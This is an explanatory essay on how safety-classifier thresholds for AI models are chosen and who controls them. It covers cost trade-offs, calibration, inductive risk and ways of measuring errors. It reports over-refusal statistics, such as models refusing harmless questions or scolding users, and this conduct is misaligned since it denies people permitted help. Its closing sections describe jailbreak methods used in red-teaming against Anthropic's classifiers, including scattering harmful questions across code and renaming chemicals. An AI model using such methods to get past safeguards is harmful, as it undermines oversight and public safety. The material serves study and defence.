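# Who Should Control the Thresholds of AI Safety Classifiers

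## What is an operating threshold, and what does moving it do?

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, the model's answers, or both for potential harm. It is separate from the model and usually much smaller. AI companies use classifiers against many kinds of misuse, from harassment to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The operating threshold is the score at or above which the system acts, for instance by blocking the request.

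No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so any threshold will turn away some people who mean no harm and let some harmful requests through. A low threshold is strict and blocks more requests than a high, lenient one. Three parties have a stake in the choice of threshold. The developer makes the model, the operator is a business that builds a product on it, and the user uses that product. A clinic that builds a symptom checker on someone else's model is an operator, and its patients are the users. In a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT, the developer and operator are the same company.

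### The path of a request

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how botulinum toxin stops a muscle from contracting. An input classifier scores the question first. The guardrail service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, checks the input against all of the operator's policies in parallel. If any policy triggers, the service sends the student a preset message and discards whatever the model had begun to produce.

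The input can include more than the student's own words. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on its Claude models cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so a user can trip a classifier with text that someone else wrote. For agents, which are models that act by calling other software, Microsoft's Foundry platform has two further checkpoints, one for what the agent proposes to send to a tool and one for what the tool returns.

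If the question passes, the model itself may still refuse it. Developers train models to decline certain requests, but this training produces no score to compare with a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the closest equivalent to an adjustable threshold, though it has only two settings. OpenAI trained a second, more conservative refusal boundary into the model and applies it to accounts that it assesses as higher risk.

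An output classifier then scores the answer, often while the model is still writing it. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. When they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, and a separate check determines whether to block the rest or let it resume.

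Systems respond to a flag in different ways. Some block the request, while others use a fallback, which sends it to a less capable model. Anthropic does both with Claude Opus 5.5. A risky virology question falls back to the older Opus 5, while an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning gets no answer. OpenAI may also escalate an account that reaches a set level of risk to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. Microsoft lets approved customers receive the classifier's findings without any blocking. If Microsoft's filter fails or runs too slowly, the request goes through unfiltered.

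The action matters to anyone choosing a threshold because it determines how serious a mistake is. After a wrongful fallback, the nursing student gets a somewhat weaker answer, or perhaps one just as good if she asked a textbook question, but a wrongful block leaves her with no answer.

### Scores

OpenAI offers operators a free moderation classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, and a verdict of flagged or not flagged. Operators can act on the verdict or apply their own thresholds to the numbers.

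Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, show where such a number can come from. Their classifier is itself a language model, and the first word of its output must be either "safe" or "unsafe". Before it produces the word, it computes a raw value for each of the two, *s* for safe and *u* for unsafe, and a standard formula turns these into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^s + e^u)

The system treats a text as unsafe if its score, p, is at or above the threshold. Wang and Li suggest preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The system would treat a text that scores 0.4 as unsafe at 0.3, but not at 0.5 or 0.7.

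A score of 0.4 means a 40% chance of harm only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that about 40% of requests scored 0.4 are harmful, about 20% of those scored 0.2, and so on. A poorly calibrated classifier can still rank requests in a sensible order, but whoever sets the threshold then has to test how often requests with a given score are harmful.

Moving the threshold has little effect on some classifiers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a classifier that outputs only a label with one that first writes out its reasoning. For the reasoning classifier, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would change almost none of its decisions.

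The names of the settings can also mislead. Operators on Foundry choose a severity level for each type of content, and the filter flags everything at or above that level. "Low" is therefore the strictest setting and "High" the most lenient, but Microsoft's overview describes "Low" as "least restrictive" and "High" as "most restrictive". An operator who relied on these descriptions would adjust the filter in the wrong direction.

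### Two errors and a worked example

A false positive, or wrongful refusal, is a harmless request that the system blocks. A false negative, or missed harm, is a harmful request that gets through. High rates of these errors are called over-refusal and under-refusal, respectively.

Engineers usually show the trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of harmful requests caught (the recall) against the share of harmless requests blocked (the false positive rate). The curve runs from the point where the system blocks nothing to the point where it blocks everything, and changing the threshold moves the system along it. For a decent classifier, the curve climbs steeply at first because the first requests blocked are the ones that look worst. It then flattens because the last few harmful requests look much like ordinary ones, and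 catching them means blocking a great many ordinary ones.

The curve doesn't show the base rate, the share of all requests that are actually harmful, which is presumably tiny for the most serious kinds of misuse. To illustrate with invented numbers, we can compare two thresholds on the same classifier for a product that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B (stricter) |
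|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 500 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 2% |

Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful. At A it is 90 out of 590. At B it is 99 out of 5,099, so about 98% of the requests the system blocks are harmless, even though it lets 99.5% of harmless requests pass.

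The averages hide the price of the move itself. B blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches, which may sound tolerable. But going from A to B adds only nine catches and about 4,500 wrongful refusals, or 500 for each extra catch. The general formula is:

wrongful refusals per extra catch = (rise in false positive rate ÷ rise in recall) × (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests)

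Here that is (0.45% ÷ 9%) × 9,999, or about 500. The first factor depends on the shape of the classifier's curve and the second on the traffic. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, the same move would add about five wrongful refusals per extra catch, and precision at B would be 67%. Two operators could therefore run the same classifier at the same threshold and get very different results because harmful requests are more common in one's traffic than in the other's.

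Measurements on real detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that detects when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When attacks made up 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1%, its estimated precision fell to 0.4%. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all harder ones. Operators can also raise precision without moving the threshold. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on AI-assisted fraud, suggests running the check only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of what the system examines.

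A developer may first decide how many refusals it will tolerate, then set the threshold to match. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers commonly set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it resisted attacks. In their final system, a first classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a second one that uses more compute. This system flagged 0.05% of live queries, which is close to the rate at threshold A.

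### Three changes that look alike to the user

If the chatbot refuses the nursing student's question on Monday and answers it on Friday, she can't tell which of three things happened in between.

The threshold may have gone up, so that her question gets the same score as before but now falls below it. Raising the threshold moves the classifier along the curve, which also lets through a larger number of harmful requests.

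The developer may instead have retrained the classifier to discriminate better, which replaces the curve with a new one. Only this can reduce both errors at once. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared several published safety classifiers on the same test items. WildGuard raised false alarms on 13.1% of harmless items and missed 10.9% of harmful ones, while Aegis raised false alarms on 18.7% and missed 16.7%. WildGuard did better on both, so moving Aegis's threshold could not have matched it on both. Llama Guard 3 raised fewer false alarms than WildGuard (4.8%) but missed far more harmful items (34.5%). We can't tell from these two rates alone whether Llama Guard 3 is a worse classifier or just a more lenient one.

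A classifier can also improve on average but get worse at the threshold where it has to operate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting models reason before giving a verdict raised their overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text. But at a 1% false positive rate, one safety classifier's recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8%.

The third possibility is a change to the policy, meaning the written rules on what counts as harmful. If the old rules covered every question about toxins and the new ones exempt textbook physiology, Monday's refusal was correct but would be an error now. Because a new policy changes which decisions count as mistakes, false positive rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

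OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, but never receives the policy itself, so changing the rules means retraining it. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as an input alongside the text they classify, so whoever runs them can rewrite the rules at any time. They are slower than traditional classifiers, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

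Real updates tend to mix the three. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses, built new training data from them and retrained the classifier. The boundary now lies closer to the dangerous material, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests. But the 85% figure isn't enough to tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a decision to allow more, which have different implications for safety.

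Retraining can also make a classifier flag more harmless requests. After researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. To a programmer, this would have looked the same as a stricter threshold or a wider safety margin (the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones).

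### Who holds which control

How much control the threshold gives therefore depends on who defines the categories and who trains the classifier. An operator that uses OpenAI's moderation scores can choose to block at 0.4 or at 0.8, but OpenAI still defines the categories and trains the classifier. OpenAI also warns that thresholds may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. An upgrade could make the operator's 0.8 threshold stricter or more lenient without the operator changing it.

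A threshold also can't make up for a classifier built for a different job. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 as a plain safe-or-unsafe check on two kinds of violation. In a curated set, the classifier caught 85% of violations and blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions for AI agents to follow, it caught 54% and blocked 10% of harmless cases. An operator worried about planted instructions needs a different classifier, and moving this one's threshold would be a poor substitute.

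There are three main ways to allocate control of a threshold. With a fixed threshold, the developer chooses the setting and operators and users cannot change it, though the developer may revise it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. With an operator-tuned threshold, the business chooses the setting, usually within the developer's limits. Microsoft lets customers of certain models pick a severity level for each category, separately for prompts and answers, but it defines "low", "medium" and "high" itself and requires approval before customers can switch off the filters for OpenAI's models. With a self-adapting threshold, software changes the setting in response to traffic, feedback or detected attacks. No person decides each change, but someone still has to choose the software's objective and limit how far it can move the threshold.

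## Can the right threshold be calculated?

A short formula would give the right threshold if everyone agreed on how bad each error is and safety classifiers produced trustworthy probabilities. But nobody has measured how bad the errors are, and few classifiers produce probabilities that the formula can use.

### The cost rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the reasoning for any system that sorts cases into two classes. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a request a probability p of being harmful. Letting the request through risks a missed harm, so the expected cost is p times the cost of a false negative, C_FN. Blocking it risks a wrongful refusal, at an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, C_FP. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking is cheaper when

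p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold t above which the system should block:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, t is 0.1, and the system should block many requests that are probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so they can be measured in any unit, such as dollars or hours, but every outcome must be measured from the same baseline. If a developer counts a useful answer as a gain of one and its refusal as a loss of one, it has counted the same answer twice, and the formula will give too lenient a threshold.

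The stricter threshold, B, refuses about 500 more harmless requests than A for each extra harmful one it catches, so B is better only if a miss is more than about 500 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The formula gives the same result: of the roughly 4,509 requests that B blocks and A lets through, nine (0.2%) are harmful, and t is 0.2% when a miss is 500 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A blocks about 500 harmless requests to catch 90 harmful ones, so it is worth having only if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

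For the most serious harms, the ratio could be almost anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrongful refusal costs a user $1 of time and annoyance, and that answering a harmful biology question has a one in a million chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. A miss then costs $10,000 on average, and B is clearly better. If the chance is one in 100 million, a miss costs $100 on average, and A is better. Nobody has the data to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

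The choice doesn't always need an exact figure, though. Someone who is sure the ratio is well above 500 can pick B without knowing whether it is 5,000 or 5 million. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) allows for such uncertainty by sorting evaluation methods partly by whether people know the right threshold exactly or only approximately.

A certain loss of $10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected cost, but a company that a $10 billion loss would bankrupt may consider the second worse. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) models thresholds for systems exposed to rare, very large liability claims and finds that the best threshold depends on risk aversion as well as the cost ratio.

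The same arithmetic can compare whole classifiers. *Safety-Flag* scores each one by

R = (1 − π) × (false positive rate) + π × λ × (miss rate)

where π is the base rate and λ is the number of wrongful flags that one miss is worth. When harmful content is rare (5% or less), the formula favours OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model that misses 54% of harmful items but flags few harmless ones. This looks less impressive next to a system that flags nothing. With a 5% base rate and λ set to 1, OLMo's published error rates give a cost of 0.12, while flagging nothing costs 0.05. With λ at 10, flagging nothing costs 0.50 and OLMo 0.36, but a larger model that misses only 9% of harmful items, Qwen2.5-32B, costs 0.22. A ranking of classifiers therefore means little until someone has said what a miss is worth.

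### Fallback and the cost of a false positive

A false positive does less harm when the safeguard is fallback instead of blocking. If a wrongful fallback does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful block, the 500 wrongful interventions needed for each extra catch at B do as much harm as 50 wrongful blocks. B is then better whenever a miss does more harm than 50 wrongful blocks. A developer that replaces blocking with fallback therefore has a reason to make the threshold stricter too, in which case more users will run into the safeguard but each will lose less.

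This assumes that fallback stops the harm as well as a block does. If the weaker model gives some help with a harmful request, catching the request is less useful. Elkan's full formula accounts for this because it compares the harm when a harmful request gets through with the harm when the classifier catches it. If fallback prevents half the damage, a miss has to be more than 100 times as bad as a block for B to be better. If it prevents only a tenth, the figure returns to 500, and the fallback doesn't justify changing the threshold.

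### Rules that avoid naming a cost

Developers and researchers often use rules that don't ask for a cost ratio. These can disagree even about A and B:

| Rule | What someone has to choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | How many wrongful refusals one miss is worth | B above about 500, A between about 6 and 500 |
| Cap on false positives | The highest acceptable rate, say 0.1% | A |
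| Youden index | Nothing | B |
| No known misses | A set of harmful test examples | Stricter than B, if the set includes harm that B misses |

The cap follows an approach named after the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, which limits the false positive rate and then catches as much harm as possible within that limit. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety classifier around Neyman and Pearson's 1933 lemma. The lemma shows that the best test at a given false positive rate compares how likely the text would be if it were harmful with how likely it would be if it were harmless. But it doesn't determine what the false positive rate should be.

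A cap is practical because a developer can check it using only harmless traffic, which every company has in bulk, without estimating the base rate. Anthropic's 0.1% refusal target on WildChat works in much the same way. Choosing a cap still involves a judgement about how many false positives to accept for each extra catch. A developer that raises its cap from 0.05% to 0.5% moves from A to B and accepts the same number of extra false positives per extra catch, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

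The Youden index is recall minus the false positive rate, and the rule picks the threshold where the index is highest. The index is 0.8995 at A and 0.985 at B. Using this rule amounts to counting one miss as equal to 9,999 wrongful refusals, because the example has 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one. If harmful requests became ten times as common, a miss would count as equal to only about a tenth as many wrongful refusals, though it would do just as much harm.

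In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) compared the Youden threshold with a "pessimistic" one, low enough to flag every harmful example in the test set. They trained three toxicity classifiers on different language models and tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. For the classifier built on BERT, a small older model, the pessimistic rule lowered the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13. Recall rose from 86% to 100%, and wrongful flags rose from 6 to 59. For the GPT-2 classifier, wrongful flags rose from 25 to 83. The Llama-3.1-8B classifier already caught every harmful text at its Youden threshold, with three wrongful flags, so the pessimistic rule changed nothing. In traffic with 9,999 harmless requests per harmful one, lowering the BERT classifier's threshold this way would add about 38,000 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request caught.

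Even then, the rule guarantees nothing about harmful texts outside the test set. In a larger collection of harmful texts, each classifier scored some at 0.07 or less, well below its pessimistic threshold. Under this rule, one strange or mislabelled example can also set the threshold for all traffic.

### Conformal calibration

A threshold that respects a cap on test data may exceed it in use. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the threshold that guards against this. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested it on filtering malicious and unwanted email. The method starts by scoring n emails that are known to be legitimate. For each new email, it counts how many of these scored at least as high, k, and computes

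(k + 1) / (n + 1)

The system acts if the result is at or below the cap. With 2,000 legitimate emails and a 1% cap, it acts on a new email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored as high. The researchers compared this with the usual method of tuning a threshold on a validation set, aiming for 1% both times:

| Classifier | Usual method: false positives, recall | Conformal: false positives, recall |
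|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, untrained | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

The conformal method kept all three under the cap, but GPT-4o lost over a third of its recall. When asked for a probability, Claude gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, which left few possible thresholds. BERT's scores took 1,176 values, which allowed a finer choice. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o, each with some randomness, produced more distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2% with 0.5% false positives. Bista and colleagues would reject the single-run GPT-4o scorer for this purpose.

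The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that new legitimate emails come from the same mix as the calibration sample. When the researchers calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, the false positive rate was 2.1%, above the 1% cap. The mix of harmless traffic presumably also shifts whenever an AI developer launches a product or attracts users from a new profession.

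Tight caps also need large samples. For a 0.1% cap, the formula requires at least 999 confirmed harmless requests, and with exactly 999 the system could block only requests that scored higher than all of them. The guarantee doesn't cover recall, so if attackers learn to disguise harmful requests, the system can miss more of them while staying within its cap.

### Why the scores often can't bear the calculation

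The cost rule requires p to be a real probability, and for serious harms p must be accurate even near zero. At a cost ratio of 500, the classifier has to distinguish a 0.1% chance of harm from a 0.3% chance. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019), a study of electricity grid security, found that cost-based thresholds reduced risk when the scores were calibrated. With uncalibrated scores the risk was high, particularly when one type of error cost far more than the other.

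All six general-purpose models that *Safety-Flag* tested as moderators were overconfident. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds behind each score by a constant fitted to labelled examples. It cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For the most overconfident model, Llama-3.1-8B, the constant was 9, which turns a raw score of 0.99 into about 0.62.

Even 0.62 is right only for traffic like the test set, where about half the items were harmful. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability to a new base rate if nothing else about the traffic has changed. In the example with 100 harmful requests in a million, the adjustment divides the odds of harm by 9,999. The request with a raw score of 0.99 then has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being harmful, and at a cost ratio of 500 the system should let it through. An operator who treated the raw score as the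 probability of harm would have blocked it. The operator also has to know the base rate to make the adjustment, and Lek and colleagues point out that in real deployments people often don't.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that a system can minimise its calibration error by predicting the base rate every time. For the example traffic, a classifier that gave every request a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that *Safety-Flag* ranked, despite its misses.

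Specialised safety classifiers have calibration problems too. Lek and colleagues measured 13 of them and found average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 9 to 26 percentage points, with the smallest gap in their own classifier. Qwen3Guard 8B, which was the best on average at ranking harmful text above harmless text, had a gap of 14 points and made more errors than theirs at over 90% confidence. The researchers blame the standard training method, which teaches a classifier to predict a single verdict word and so encourages it to rely on particular words or phrases. In one test, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the decision. Confident errors like these are hard to fix with a threshold, because one high enough to let the harmless requests through would also let through many harmful ones.

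The problem is worse for classifiers that reason before answering. In one example from *Reasoning's Razor*, the probability a model gave to "unsafe" for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as it wrote out its reasoning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that a reasoning classifier whose scores were almost all zero or one kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were capped at 1%. The paper's alternative, which gives a score without reasoning, had a calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. Calibrated scores make errors easier to predict, but there can still be many of them. When the alternative checked answers sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of the harmless ones.

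When scores are too extreme but still rank cases correctly, Elkan suggests finding by experiment the raw score at which the true probability equals t. For rare harms, this takes a lot of labelling. At t = 0.2%, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 requests near the threshold to find ten harmful ones. The method also fails if nearly all the scores are tied at zero or one, because there are too few scores in between to test.

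### The argument from inductive risk

Better scores would still leave someone to decide what each error costs. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether that someone has to be the expert who assesses the evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it does. The argument, as Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, reconstructs it, runs roughly like this:

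1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. So to accept or reject one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
6. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A safety classifier that blocks a request in effect accepts the hypothesis that the request is harmful, and the threshold sets how much evidence that requires. The cost rule can calculate a threshold only from values that someone has already chosen.

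Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also take inductive risks before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, accept data and interpret results. Karaca applies this to binary classifiers. Many models fit the same training data, and developers choose among them partly by deciding how heavily to penalise each kind of error during training. The data don't determine those penalties, so he concludes that developers have to make social value judgements while building the model. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks some arguments of this type reach their conclusion too quickly, because designers often have purely evidential reasons for their choices. He still accepts that other values play a part once designers put those reasons into practice.

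### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine that might contain live virus, and a vet deciding whether to give the same vaccine to a monkey. A mistake with the child would be worse, so the doctor should demand stronger evidence of safety. A scientist who declared the vaccine safe or unsafe would impose one standard on both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability that the vaccine is safe, and the doctor and the vet should each weigh it against the consequences of a mistake.

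This seems like a good case for having one party produce the score and another set the threshold. The developer would publish a probability, as OpenAI's moderation service roughly does, and each operator would decide how much evidence of harm to require. A children's game and a crime novelist's writing tool could use the same violence score with very different thresholds.

The main objection, argued by Douglas and later by Daniel Steel, is that assigning a probability already requires judgements about which data, background knowledge and models to accept. Johnson makes a similar point about machine learning in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, where values can enter through design choices as well as through the data and the final decision. Eric Winsberg argued that climate modellers' choices build values into their estimates of uncertainty, but Parker replied that he had exaggerated the influence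 of those values.

Elkan proves that changing the share of harmless examples in a classifier's training data can have the same effect as moving its threshold. If a developer discards four out of five harmless examples and leaves the threshold at 0.5, the classifier should in theory make the same decisions as one trained on all the examples with a threshold of 1/6. The operator sees a threshold of 0.5 and can't tell that the developer has made the system stricter. Elkan's base-rate adjustment can undo this, but only if the developer discloses the mix of training examples.

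An operator who moves the threshold does not change what counts as "harmful." That depends on a policy that the developer usually wrote, whereas whether a vaccine contains live virus is a question of fact.

How a classifier's score is reported also matters. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgements. Developers face a similar problem when they simplify a score. When Microsoft sorts content into low, medium and high severity, it decides which distinctions its customers can act on.

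Jeffrey also leaves the decision to people who use the result or are affected by it, and for a classifier these may be different people. If a writing tool blocks too many murder scenes, the operator loses customers and the novelists lose time, so they have good reason to weigh that error properly. If a clinic's symptom checker helps someone make botulinum toxin, the victims may be people who have never heard of the clinic. Every wrongful refusal hurts the clinic, but failing to block the toxin request would hurt it very little, so by Jeffrey's reasoning the clinic has a much weaker claim to set the threshold for toxins than for, say, swearing.

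## How are wrongful refusals and missed harms measured?

Any rule for choosing a threshold depends on the rate of wrongful refusals, the rate of missed harms, or both, and neither is easy to estimate. A developer can list every request its classifier blocked, but someone has to read them to learn how many were harmless. There is no such list of the harmful requests that got through, because the system treated them like any other request it allowed. Researchers therefore rely heavily on test prompts they have already sorted into harmless and harmful.

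### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Most everyday questions never trigger a refusal, so test designers look for harmless ones that sound harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of them, 25 for each of ten types, including questions about the best way to gut a fish and how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It also includes 200 harmful versions, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

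The researchers read the answers themselves and sorted them into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked about ways to kill time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. Its over-refusal rate was either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale instead and gives the highest score to responses that scold the user or refuse even safe related requests.

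By 2024, some newer models could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated prompt writing to build a bigger and harder test. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts and turn each into five that only sound harmful. Three other models then voted on which ones were safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers added 600 harmful ones as a check. They also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused. A developer can use the hard prompts to compare models, but not to estimate how often models refuse real users.

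The labels can also be wrong. Cui and colleagues calculate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could be harmful, and a model is marked down for rightly refusing one of these. The share is probably higher among the hard prompts, since models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts.

Among the 32 models in that study, those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers.

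These results conflict less than they seem to. Cui and colleagues measured safety by how often a model refused harmful prompts, so a general tendency to refuse raises both the safety score and the rate of wrongful refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted harmless answers to harmful prompts as safe. Of the models they tested, Qwen-2.5-7B rarely made either kind of error (it refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones), while Airavata often made both (40.7% and 11.7%). Neither study's correlation can be used to predict the effect of a new threshold, because both studies compare different models, not different thresholds on the same classifier.

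More recent tests are narrower. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that accept audio, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the benchmark's harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, plus 15 prompts that they should refuse. It counts a block by the provider's filter as a refusal, so the score reflects the combined effect of the model and the filter.

The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different test with the same name, using 166 prompts of the kinds that leading models usually refuse. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals. But the designers didn't select these prompts for being harmless, so a high score could also reflect more missed harms.

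### Refusals in live traffic

Developers can also measure the share of real users' requests that the system refuses. This avoids artificial prompts, but it includes correct refusals. When harmful requests are very rare, correct refusals add little to the share, so it is a reasonable substitute for the false positive rate.

The refusal rate becomes a less reliable measure of wrongful refusals once users adapt. If toxicologists give up on a chatbot that keeps refusing them, its refusal rate falls even though the classifier is no better. A developer can avoid some of this distortion with a shadow deployment, which runs a new classifier on live traffic without acting on its verdicts.

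### Looking for missed harms

The simplest test for missed harm is a fixed set of harmful prompts. The test requires judging whether each answer is harmful, which is harder than spotting a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI models as judges and found that the models agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful answers.

To test the prompt and image filters on its ChatGPT Images 2.0 system, OpenAI had a model judge images for policy violations and took the consensus of ten judgements. It then calculated recall, the share of violating images that each filter caught and the share that at least one of them caught. Any violating image that the judge missed would be left out of the total. If the filters tend to miss the same images as the judge, their true recall is lower than the measured figure.

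Fixed sets also go out of date as attackers invent new methods. In red-teaming, people attack the system to find its weaknesses, and a bug bounty pays them when they succeed. Both can turn up methods that nobody has listed, but the results depend on who takes part, how long they try and how much they can earn.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of both errors in one family of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

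The researchers first built a prototype to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. They estimate that about 183 people took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours in total. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that met this standard. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impractical.

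Some of the partial successes may not have been real misses. Participants often gained points by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, or by getting a very long answer that happened to include items on the marking scheme. An apparent universal jailbreak in one report relied on a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

The researchers then trained a more practical version, covering only chemical weapons. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals on OR-Bench to rise by at most five percentage points over the model without classifiers. Of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from the training data, 86% succeeded without classifiers and under 5% succeeded with them. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage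 points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% therefore come from different systems. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 86% also depends on the choice of attacks, because the researchers discarded any that failed against a model with no safety training. A random sample of queries from the bug bounty succeeded only about 14% of the time against a safety-trained model without classifiers, probably because participants had softened their questions.

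Cunningham and colleagues began the 2026 version by looking for weaknesses in the earlier design. They found that attackers could scatter a harmful question across pieces of computer code, or have the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. The old output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss these attacks. The new system checks the two together. Its first stage is a linear probe, a calculation on the model's activations that takes very little compute, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

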